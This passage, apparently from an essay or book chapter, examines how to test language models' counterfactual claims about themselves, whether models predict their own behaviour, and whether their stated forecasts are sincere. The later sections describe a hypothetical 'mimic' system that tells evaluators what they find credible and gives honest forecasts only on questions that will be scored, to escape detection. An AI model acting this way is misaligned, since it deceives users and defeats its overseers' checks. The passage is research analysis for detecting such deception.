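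The teams did better when they had to recommend policies. Depending on the test, between 25% and 100% of their recommendations had results in the acceptable range. This fits Dawid's view that a good decision can require much less than a full account of causes. But the worker who lost her job in May has asked for more than a good decision. To answer her, a language model has to choose between economists' accounts of what rate cuts do, and it could apply each account without error and still choose the wrong one.

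## Counterfactual claims a model makes about itself

When a model writes "Without that article on the governor's speech, I would have said 40%", anyone who has the prompt can test the claim by rerunning the model without the article. The worker who lost her job in May can't rerun the spring with a rate cut. As before, we can read the model's sentence as a claim about what the program outputs, so it doesn't matter here whether the model believes anything.

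### The test, step by step

A single rerun proves little, because a model can give different numbers for the same prompt. Suppose the model forecast 70% with the article in the prompt. A proper test goes like this:

1. Turn the claim into something countable. For example, an evaluator could count forecasts of 55% or more, since 55% is halfway between 70% and 40%.
2. Run the original prompt many times and record how often the forecast is 55% or more.
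3. Delete the article, change nothing else, and run the new prompt equally often.
4. Compare the two rates.

If 27 of 30 forecasts reach 55% with the article and 6 of 30 do without it, the rate falls from 90% to 20%, and the claim is well supported. If 25 of 30 still reach 55% without the article, the article made little difference.

### Claims from real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of investigations of this kind. In one, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a piece of code containing a function called randomNum, with two inputs named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

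They also tested rival explanations. Gemma made the error 93% of the time when it saw the function alone, so the surrounding code didn't cause it. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs did only reduced the error rate to 73%. With the names "upper" and "lower", the rate was 57%. The names seem to have suggested a range that the arithmetic didn't support.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for such cases by collecting 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It then ran roughly 10 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, editing the prompt and collecting 30 new responses each time. Another model answered the same yes-or-no question about every response, such as whether it misstated the range, so that the rates were comparable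 across experiments.

Each investigation produced up to four claims, half of them meant to be true and half false. Every claim states that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues called a claim true if the measured rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and excluded the edits in between. With 30 responses per prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates can reach 13 points. A real change of 30 points could easily be measured as 20 or 40, so a single cut-off at 30 would have mislabelled many claims.

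The false claims are plausible because they come from explanations that Opus considered worth testing. The researchers removed claims whose causes were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results they couldn't reproduce. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The unfiltered set was slightly harder for models, but the main conclusions didn't change.

### How well models judge such claims

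An outside model can predict the results fairly well from the conversation alone. Given a true claim and a false one about Gemma, Opus 4.8 would rate the true one as more probable about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well. Karvonen and colleagues then gave these models three tools for reading Gemma's internal activity, but none helped, and two made Gemini's predictions worse. One tool describes this activity in English, but its descriptions explicitly identified the edited feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims where it was.

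To find out how well models judge claims about themselves, the researchers put the question to two Qwen models as a follow-up in the same conversation. One test used planted hints. In some prompts, a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In others, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's view of the answer. Every response agreed with the hint, and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without it. The correct answer was yes in half the cases. These approximate accuracies follow from the error rates in the paper:

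| Model that gave the answers | Hint | Itself, before training | Itself, after training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 87% | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam cue | 50% | 65% | 83% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam cue | 59% | 72% | 80% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so a user would have learned very little by asking either of them whether a hint had mattered.

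The training data contained roughly 37,000 claims for the small model and 40,000 for the large one, each with its measured answer. None of this training targeted planted hints, so the improvement in the table comes from a more general skill. On new claims from other conversations, both trained models ranked true claims above false ones about as well as Opus. So training helps a lot, but it mostly brings a model up to the level of a capable outside model.

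Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Although the explanations helped weak models, they misled strong ones because they were confident, specific and often wrong.

### Models predicting themselves and each other

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether language models can predict their own responses better than an outside observer can. They asked models about their responses to a hypothetical prompt, for example what the second character would be, or whether the response would be an even number. They then ran the prompt separately to check the predictions.

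Without training on this task, models did about as badly as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers therefore trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict its own behaviour and GPT-4o to predict Llama's, using the same examples. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. In the reverse experiment, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

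Binder and colleagues next changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without further training it to predict itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers took these results as evidence of introspection. Perhaps the model works out its answer internally and then reports that answer's second character.

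The models had this advantage only on short answers. They couldn't predict the length of a response or the name of a character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answer, which is the question closest to ours. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

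Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on their claims about prompt edits, with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model on about 24,000 claims about either itself or the other model. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. They report that Li and colleagues did find an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on planted hints. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more data to appear on varied claims. So far, there is little evidence that a model can predict how an edit will affect it better than another model can.

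### The smallest change that would alter the answer

In these experiments, somebody else proposed the edit, but a user may want the model to propose one. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease, and his doctor asks what would have made the risk low. The model might answer that it would have predicted low risk at a pressure of 110. That could be true and still mislead the doctor if the model would also have predicted low risk at 130.

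In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on simplified questions about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each question had only two to four features, so the researchers could ask a model about every combination of feature values, nearly 2,000 per topic, and find the smallest change that would alter each answer. They checked each change a model proposed in a fresh conversation, because seeing its original answer may influence the model.

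When simply asked for a change that would alter the answer, the models nearly always gave one that worked but was usually far too big. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, in 46% of cases it chose the largest house available, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Only about 3% of all the models' proposals were the smallest possible change.

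When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually made one that was too small. On the income questions, the share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all topics, the models found the smallest change about 15% of the time, and no model did so more than 32% of the time on any topic.

The models' answers were fairly stable, so random variation doesn't explain the failures. Bad arithmetic doesn't explain them either, since o3 was perfect at identifying the smallest of several changes. Mayne and colleagues found no explicit attempt by another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, to predict its own answer in 30 samples of its written reasoning. The model wrote as if it were describing another system. Instructing it to predict its own behavior raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

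These models are now old, and more recent ones may do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and short texts so that their own classification would change. The edits worked 12 percentage points more often with each doubling of model size. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship with ability, but their task was harder. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close an edit stayed to the original text but did not test whether a smaller edit would have worked.

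They also found that asking a model to name the important words before editing made its edits look more like a person's, but didn't consistently make them work more often. An explanation can therefore become more convincing without becoming more accurate. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, also led by Mayne, in which models' explanations did help others predict the models' behaviour. Those explanations were about simple classifications, not puzzling mistakes in long conversations.

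### What the rerun leaves open

Rerunning the edited prompt shows how often the model gives a particular answer, but not what one specific response would have been. The same problem arises with the patient who recovered, and the same bounds apply.

Sometimes the bounds on how many responses would have changed are narrow enough that we know what would have happened in nearly every case. If we treat the rates for Gemma's error as exact, at least 96% of the wrong responses would have been right with the inputs renamed. But suppose a model always predicts a rate cut when it sees an article, and does so half the time without it. The 50-point drop is enough to call true the model's claim that the article changed its prediction. Yet half of the predictions would have been the same without the article, and we can't tell from the rates which ones.

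A false claim can leave even more uncertainty about individual responses. If the rate is 50% both with and without the article, the article may still have reversed every response, as the treatment does in the second coin-toss model.

### Reusing the noise

For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model uses a fixed calculation to turn the prompt and the text so far into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then uses random numbers to pick one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) treats this process as a structural causal model in which the random numbers, or noise, are the unobserved factors. An ordinary rerun draws new noise, but to find what a particular response would have been with a different prompt, Pearl's method requires us to edit the prompt and keep the original noise.

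The answer then depends on how the sampler uses random numbers to choose words. In the Gumbel-max method, the sampler draws a separate random number for each word from the Gumbel distribution, adds it to the logarithm of the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest total. Another method lays the words along a line from 0 to 1, in a fixed order, and gives each a stretch as long as its probability. The sampler then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose stretch contains it. Both methods pick each word with exactly the probability the model gives it.

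Suppose that a model answers with one of three words, "cut", "hold" or "raise", and that it wrote "hold" when the article was in the prompt. The noise values below are one example:

| | cut | hold | raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with the article | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Probability without it | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Gumbel noise, kept the same | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Total with the article | −1.0 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
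| Total without it | −2.1 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Stretch of the line with the article | 0 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Stretch without it | 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 1 |

Under the Gumbel-max method, "hold" has the highest total with or without the article, so the model would still have written "hold" if the article had been deleted. This is true for any noise that originally produced "hold". Deleting the article doubles the probabilities of "hold" and "raise" and lowers that of "cut", so neither "raise" nor "cut" can end up with a higher total than "hold".

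With the line, the model wrote "hold" because the random number was between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the article, that whole range belongs to "raise", so the model would certainly have written "raise". An ordinary rerun gives "hold" and "raise" a 40% chance each under both methods, so nobody could tell the methods apart by rerunning the model, however many times they did it. The order of the words on the line also matters, because if "raise" came before "hold", the model would still have written "hold" without the article.

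Chatzi and colleagues prefer the Gumbel-max method because it keeps the original word unless that word has become less likely relative to another. They acknowledge Haugh and Singal's argument that this isn't appropriate for every use. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that Gumbel-max counterfactuals always increase the probability of the word the model produced. The choice of method, rather than evidence about the model, therefore favours the conclusion that the edit made no difference to that word.

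If nobody saved the noise, possible values can be inferred from the text. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this for Gumbel noise in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, then use the inferred noise to generate alternative texts. This usually gives probabilities rather than a single answer. If the model in our example had written "cut" with the article, the Gumbel-max method would give each of the three words a one-third chance without it. The line would give "cut" a one-third chance and "hold" two-thirds.

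The choice of method matters at every word of a longer text. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds treasure but loses everything she loves. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and kept the same sampling noise. The next few sentences stayed almost the same, but Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back. The new name slightly changed the probabilities, and once one word differed, later words depended on it. A forecast that follows several paragraphs of reasoning could change in the same way.

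### Whether the sampling code settles the matter

A developer who has the code and the noise from a model's run can edit the prompt, reuse the noise and see what the model outputs. It may therefore seem enough to look up which method the sampler used.

She still has to decide what counts as the same noise. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each position in the response. But if an edit adds a word near the start, the later words move to new positions and get different noise, just as events in the strategy game got different random numbers when the Inca built one ship fewer. If the generator also serves other users, a shorter response might have changed the random numbers used for their responses and for the rest of this conversation.

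A counterfactual claim can also be true without being relevant to the user's question. Suppose the developer's sampler uses the line, and she swaps "hold" and "raise" in the vocabulary list. Every probability stays the same, as does everything the network calculates from the article. Yet "Without the article, I would have written 'raise'" would be true of a response from before the swap and false of an otherwise identical one from after it. The code determines what the program would have printed with the same random numbers, but that is a poor answer to a user who wants to know whether the forecast relied on the article. The user would learn more from the two rows of probabilities.

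The difficulty disappears if the sampler always picks the most probable word. A single rerun then shows what the response would have been, provided the computer repeats its calculations exactly. Mayne and colleagues ran all their models except o3 this way.

### Edits, hosted models and lucky guesses

A rerun tests the claim only if the edit changes what the claim is about and nothing else. Deleting an article also makes the prompt shorter and may remove the only clue to the date. Replacing it with an article on another topic avoids both problems but tests a slightly different claim. "Without that article" could mean either edit. Later messages may also refer to the article and make no sense without it. In the claims about Gemma, about a tenth of the edits changed more than one thing, and roughly another tenth of the results didn't reproduce when an AI agent repeated the described edit.

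A claim about the model's own reasoning, such as "I would have said 40% if I hadn't considered the oil price," is even harder to test. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the responses of 12 downloadable models. They counted a case as faithful only if the reasoning fitted the answer both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changed the reasoning or the answer. Almost half of the cases failed, mostly because the reasoning didn't fit the answer. They had trouble applying the test to models that run only on a company's servers, because security checks can prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. When they pasted the reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as a message from the user.

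Companies also update and withdraw their models. After an update, a rerun tests a different program from the one that made the claim. After a withdrawal, nobody outside the company can run the test, and the claim becomes almost as hard to check as one about the March rate cut. Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues found a way to keep the behaviour nearly constant during training, but the model's predictions didn't become more accurate.

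Finally, a model can make a correct claim about itself without insight into its own workings. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it explained that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The model could have correctly said, "If it had been last, I would probably have chosen something else," but anyone who knew that it favoured the top of a list could have guessed the same.

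How a model gets the answer right doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know what an edit would do, but it matters more when nobody can make the edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved differently because it recognised, without mentioning it, that it was being tested. An evaluator may not be able to find out by deleting a sentence from the prompt. In such cases, a good record on claims that people can check would be much more reassuring if it came from insight than if the model had merely learned what usually influences models like it.

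## Whether a forecast says what the model believes

Most of the tests so far treat a forecast as a program's output, so they work whether or not the model believes it. But the homeowner may want to know whether the 70% she got is the model's own estimate or a number chosen to suit its audience. She can't tell from scores, because a forecast's accuracy doesn't show whether it is sincere. Language models' answers seem to reflect the norm that people should say what they believe. When Zheng and colleagues asked models what a speaker could say in various situations, their answers had the speaker assert what she believed even if her evidence supported the opposite. That doesn't show that models follow this norm in their own forecasts.

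### Two forecasters with the same record

Suppose that a panel of economists rates the forecasts of two systems, and assume for now that each system has an estimate of its own. One system, the reporter, states that estimate. The other, the mimic, states whatever number the panel would find most credible. On the thousands of questions asked so far, the panel's opinion has matched what both systems had worked out, so their forecasts have been identical. They have the same Brier score and the same calibration, and they pass the same coherence checks. Then they get three new questions:

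| Question | Reporter | Mimic | When the outcome is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bank cut in June? | 70% | 70% | June |
| Will it cut in September? | 95% | 75% | September |
| Would a cut in March have lowered unemployment? | 40% | 80% | Never |

As in an earlier example, both systems have detected a pattern in the committee's speeches that points to a September cut and that the panel has missed. Both also estimate that a March cut probably would not have helped. The panel believes it would have, so the mimic does not report its own estimates.

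Over many questions like the September one, scores will distinguish the two systems. The reporter's expected Brier score is better by (0.95 − 0.75)², or 0.04, and its lead reaches two standard errors after about 19 independent questions. But a developer normally has only one system and doesn't know which kind it is. If it keeps forecasting 75% for events that happen 95% of the time, she learns that its forecasts were too low, but not whether they matched what it believed, because a sincere system that had missed the pattern would have the same record.

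A cleverer mimic could avoid even this by predicting which questions will have outcomes, giving its own estimate on those, and giving the panel's opinion on the rest. Every additional scored question would then confirm its accuracy, yet it would still give 80% for March. More outcomes narrow the problem because they lower the scores of systems that repeat the panel's mistakes on questions that resolve, but they can't help with questions that only people will ever judge.

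Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021, where "latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. They contrasted a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents internally, with a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would infer from limited evidence (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026).

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn the problem into mathematics. In their main example, developers train a system to answer questions about weather reports. They can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind, but nobody measured the sunshine, so no reward can depend directly on whether the sun shone. Friedl and colleagues prove two results about systems that do as well as possible however their circumstances change:

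- If the evaluators make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, every such system ends up imitating the evaluators.
- If the evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator, because an imitator and an honest system earn the same reward.

The proof for error-free training shows only that an imitator is possible. It assumes that training selects systems by their behaviour alone and does not favour any among equally capable ones. Real training might favour the simpler system, but it is unclear whether that would be the honest one. Friedl and colleagues also call an answer honest if it names the outcome that the system considers most probable. By that definition, "the bank will cut" is honest whether the system puts the chance of a cut at 51% or 95%. Probability forecasts need a stricter definition, under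 which a forecast is honest only if the stated probability matches the system's estimate.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way around the problem. Developers would train the model under oversight of varying quality, tell it the quality each time, and then ask it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. But nobody can supply an example of ideal evaluation for the March question, so the model would have to extrapolate from worse evaluators, and nobody could check the result.

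### Five measures of confidence

To catch a mimic, a developer needs evidence of its estimate apart from the number it writes for the panel. She could take five measurements of a model's confidence in a June cut, and these are results she might get:

| Measure | How she takes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | Ask for a probability | 70% |
| Probability of "yes" | Ask for "yes" or "no" and read off the probability the network gives to "yes" | 97% |
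| Repeated samples | Ask for a probability 50 times | 55% to 80% |
| Bets | Offer a ticket that pays £1 after a cut, at various prices | Buys at 65p or less |
| Probe | Run a trained classifier on the network's activations | 62% |

These results needn't conflict. A model that is 70% confident of a cut should say "yes" nearly every time someone asks for its best guess, so the 97% is the probability that the model answers "yes", not the probability of a cut. Longer answers are also affected by wording. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer, so predictable phrasing raises the average regardless of what the bank will do. Bets depend on the model's attitude to risk as well as its confidence.

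A probe is a small program that reads activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on examples with known answers, so what it measures depends on those answers.

Researchers disagree on which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study in which written confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, one in which token probabilities did better on less common questions, and one in which agreement between repeated answers did better than written confidence. It finds that which measure does best can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers stay the same.

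### How far the measures agree

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared models' confidence with their bets on Metaculus questions. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely each event was. Separately, they showed the models the market's probability and asked them to bet up to $100. A model that gives an event a 60% chance should bet against it if the market's probability is 75%. Each model bet on the side its own estimate implied at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the opposite side.

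The models may have treated the market's probability as evidence and changed their minds, but this wouldn't explain a bet in the wrong direction, because moving part of the way from 60% towards 75% still leaves a cut overpriced. One of the two confidence measures came from asking for "T" or "F", which has the same weakness as the 97% above, though the written numbers didn't match the bets well either. Perhaps some models ignored the price and backed whichever outcome they thought more likely. All but one of the models bet sensibly on a fair coin when Pal and colleagues tested them, but that test can't detect this habit because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

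More recent models look much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models for 16 responses to each of 500 cases in three areas: kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Three responses were judgements of probability and thirteen were decisions, some of them bets. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 with one hidden number z for each case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, their equation is

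log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b log(z / (1 − z))

where P is the probability of deciding yes, and a and b (which is positive) describe how the model approaches that kind of decision. If the equation fits, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely.

For the most capable models, predictions from z ordered pairs of responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, the written probability alone gave over 90% of the improvement over guessing that all the other responses gave together. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability if the prompt described the decision as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

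Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for information that a model uses in its decisions but leaves out of its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. The model's decisions then contain information that the 30% doesn't. They found this in all 16 combinations of model and medical task. Adding the decision to the written probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by around 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

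A model can be sincere and still write a number that doesn't fully capture its estimate, because written numbers are noisy. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's ratings of the same answers in two separate runs had a correlation of only 0.63. If the model's decision is based on the same estimate, the decision will add information beyond the number.

Some of the variation also comes from the reasoning a model happens to write. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. What "the model" believes may therefore differ from one conversation to the next.

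None of these experiments would detect a model that imitated the panel in its bets and decisions as well as its forecasts. A single probability would explain all its behaviour, but that probability would be the panel's opinion rather than the model's own. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated system.

### Probes on forecasting questions

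A probe might do better, because it uses the model's activations instead of relying on its statements or actions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from OpenForesight, the set written from news articles. The models gave short answers, such as a name, with a probability that the answer was right. The researchers trained probes on questions that had already resolved to predict from the activations whether the model's answer was right, then tested them on other questions.

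The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and how often the answers were right, so lower is better. Ranking is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Gap, written | Gap, probe | Ranking, written | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
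| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The Eternis result is weak evidence for the title's suggestion that the models have information they leave out of their answers. The probe was no better than the written numbers at telling right answers from wrong ones. It was better calibrated, but it had been trained on outcomes, which show how often answers like these are right. When the model wrote 93%, it was right 70% of the time. An evaluator with the same outcomes could read "93%" as 70%. Sarfati and colleagues tried a similar correction in a separate test on mathematics. For the model they had trained to state its confidence well, the corrected numbers had a slightly smaller gap than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

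GLM-4.5-Air provides better evidence, because relabelling the numbers can't improve their ranking. The probe's lead remained after the researchers removed cases where the model's reasoning had already given away its probability. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar check left a smaller lead that could be due to chance. (Sarfati and colleagues work for Eternis, which makes the forecaster, and for Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models.)

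Even a probe with a real lead may not be detecting a belief about the event. The Eternis model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles in its prompt contained the answer, and on about 30% when they didn't. The probe could therefore do well partly by detecting whether the articles contain an obvious candidate answer.

Sarfati and colleagues also removed single articles from the prompts. In 460 cases this changed the written probability by more than five points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning didn't noticeably change. The probe's output still usually moved in the same direction as the forecast in those 107 cases, which suggests that the probe can reveal influences missing from the reasoning. Some of these cases may be noise, since each probability was an average of only three responses.

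### When an internal state would count as a belief

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed four conditions for calling something inside a language model a belief. It should be generally accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across topics, and the model should use it to produce its answers.

Accuracy is the easiest to check. The probes are accurate to some extent, though an internal state can be a belief and still be wrong about June. To check coherence, an evaluator could take probe readings for "the bank will cut" and "the bank will not cut" and see whether they add up to 100%. So far, researchers have mostly tested the coherence of what models write. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. Inconsistencies in its answers would have given a bettor a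 guaranteed profit of about 0.2% of the money staked on average, and at least 1% in six of the 100 combinations. People's beliefs are hardly more coherent, so requiring perfect coherence would be too strict.

Uniformity is harder to achieve, as the Eternis probe's calibration gap rose from 0.044 on its usual questions to 0.064 on sport and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The probe still did better than the written numbers on both, but if the meaning of its output shifts between news sources, it may shift further between questions about the June vote and questions about the effect of a March cut.

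Use is the condition most relevant to sincerity. In Sarfati and colleagues' experiments, the probe's reading and the written forecast tended to change together when the prompt changed, but the new prompt could have caused both changes. To show that the model uses the state, researchers would have to alter the state directly and see whether the forecast changes accordingly. Results from agents suggest some caution. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) examined 682 occasions when an agent's preferred action changed. At least one of the agent's six reports about the current situation changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only 14 of those occasions. The agents' confidence may have changed without affecting whether any report was right, or they may have changed their plans for reasons unrelated to those reports.

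### The wrong thing to find

The most serious objection to probes is that they may find what people would say instead of what the model believes, which is the problem of the reporter and the mimic again, inside the network. Suppose the network represents both how likely a cut is and how likely informed readers think it is. If the two agree on nearly all the training questions, a probe could learn either. It might then give 95% or 75% on the September question, and 40% or 80% on the March question.

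Forecasting questions help a little in separating a model's beliefs from public opinion, because events often surprise people. A probe trained on outcomes is penalized for following public opinion where it was wrong. But outcomes aren't labels for the model's beliefs. The probe will learn to combine whatever activations best predict outcomes, and its forecasts may be more accurate than any estimate the model itself uses. To train a probe on belief directly, researchers would need examples where they already knew what the model believed.

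To use the probe on an open question, researchers have to train it on something else, such as resolved questions, and hope it still works. They can never check whether it works on the March question.

Some probes need no labels. A method that Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2022 looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that are confident and add up to one. A direction that represents "informed readers expect a cut" would pass that test just as well as one that represents "there will be a cut". Favouring confident values also suits settled facts better than forecasts, where 60% may be the right answer.

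A mimic might also have worked out only what the panel thinks about March, without forming an estimate of its own that a probe could find. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers a similar problem in models that can answer as different characters, one truthful and one not. A probe could recover the truthful character's knowledge while the model answers as the untruthful one, but only if the network represents that knowledge whichever character is answering.

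### If the model has no beliefs

A sceptic can go further and deny that any model has beliefs to report. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, set out an argument for this while granting that models represent the world. False beliefs are defective, but some other representations can be false without being defective. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant isn't making a mistake, even if she has never worked in one. Training on text rewards a model's internal states for helping to predict the next token, so a false representation of the world isn't defective if it predicts the text perfectly. On this argument, even an accurate internal model of the economy wouldn't be a set of beliefs.

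Hofweber and colleagues think the argument may work for models trained only to predict text. But further training can reward truthful answers, and truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for. This reply seems strongest for models trained on resolved forecasting questions, where the reward depends on what happened. It is weaker for a model trained on the panel's ratings, because the panel can approve of false answers.

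According to Smolin and Wilder, another school of philosophers cares less about what the states are for and holds that a system has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its actions well enough. The best models come fairly close to that standard. Smolin and Wilder admit that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the hidden number is a belief.

The sceptic can still keep a useful notion of honesty. She could call a forecast honest if it matches the probability that best explains the model's other choices, such as its bets. She could also require that the forecast not depend on the audience. An evaluator can test this by rerunning the prompt and telling the model that different economists will rate its answer. If the forecast moves towards their known opinions, and the prompt has given the model no new evidence about the bank, then the forecast was at least partly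 aimed at the audience. The evaluator learns less if the forecast stays the same, because a mimic might ignore the description and keep aiming at the panel that really rates it. For claims where even this is too hard to test, the evaluator can use the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues, which doesn't require the model to have beliefs.

### What a sincere answer is worth

Suppose a model writes 75% for a September rate cut, but its bets and several good probes all point to 95%. This is strong evidence that the 75% was insincere. Whether the homeowner should expect a cut depends on how often such 95% readings have come true on questions whose outcomes the model couldn't have remembered. If they have a good record, she can use the reading as a forecast, and the model's sincerity hardly matters to her. Otherwise, she has learned what the model believes but little about whether the bank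 will cut rates.

The worker who lost her job can't make that comparison. If the model tells her that a March cut would probably have lowered unemployment, but every internal measure suggests that its estimate is 40%, she has good reason to stop trusting its answer. She has no comparable reason to trust the 40%, because the model's activations depend on its training text and her prompt, and neither contains observations from a spring in which the bank cut.
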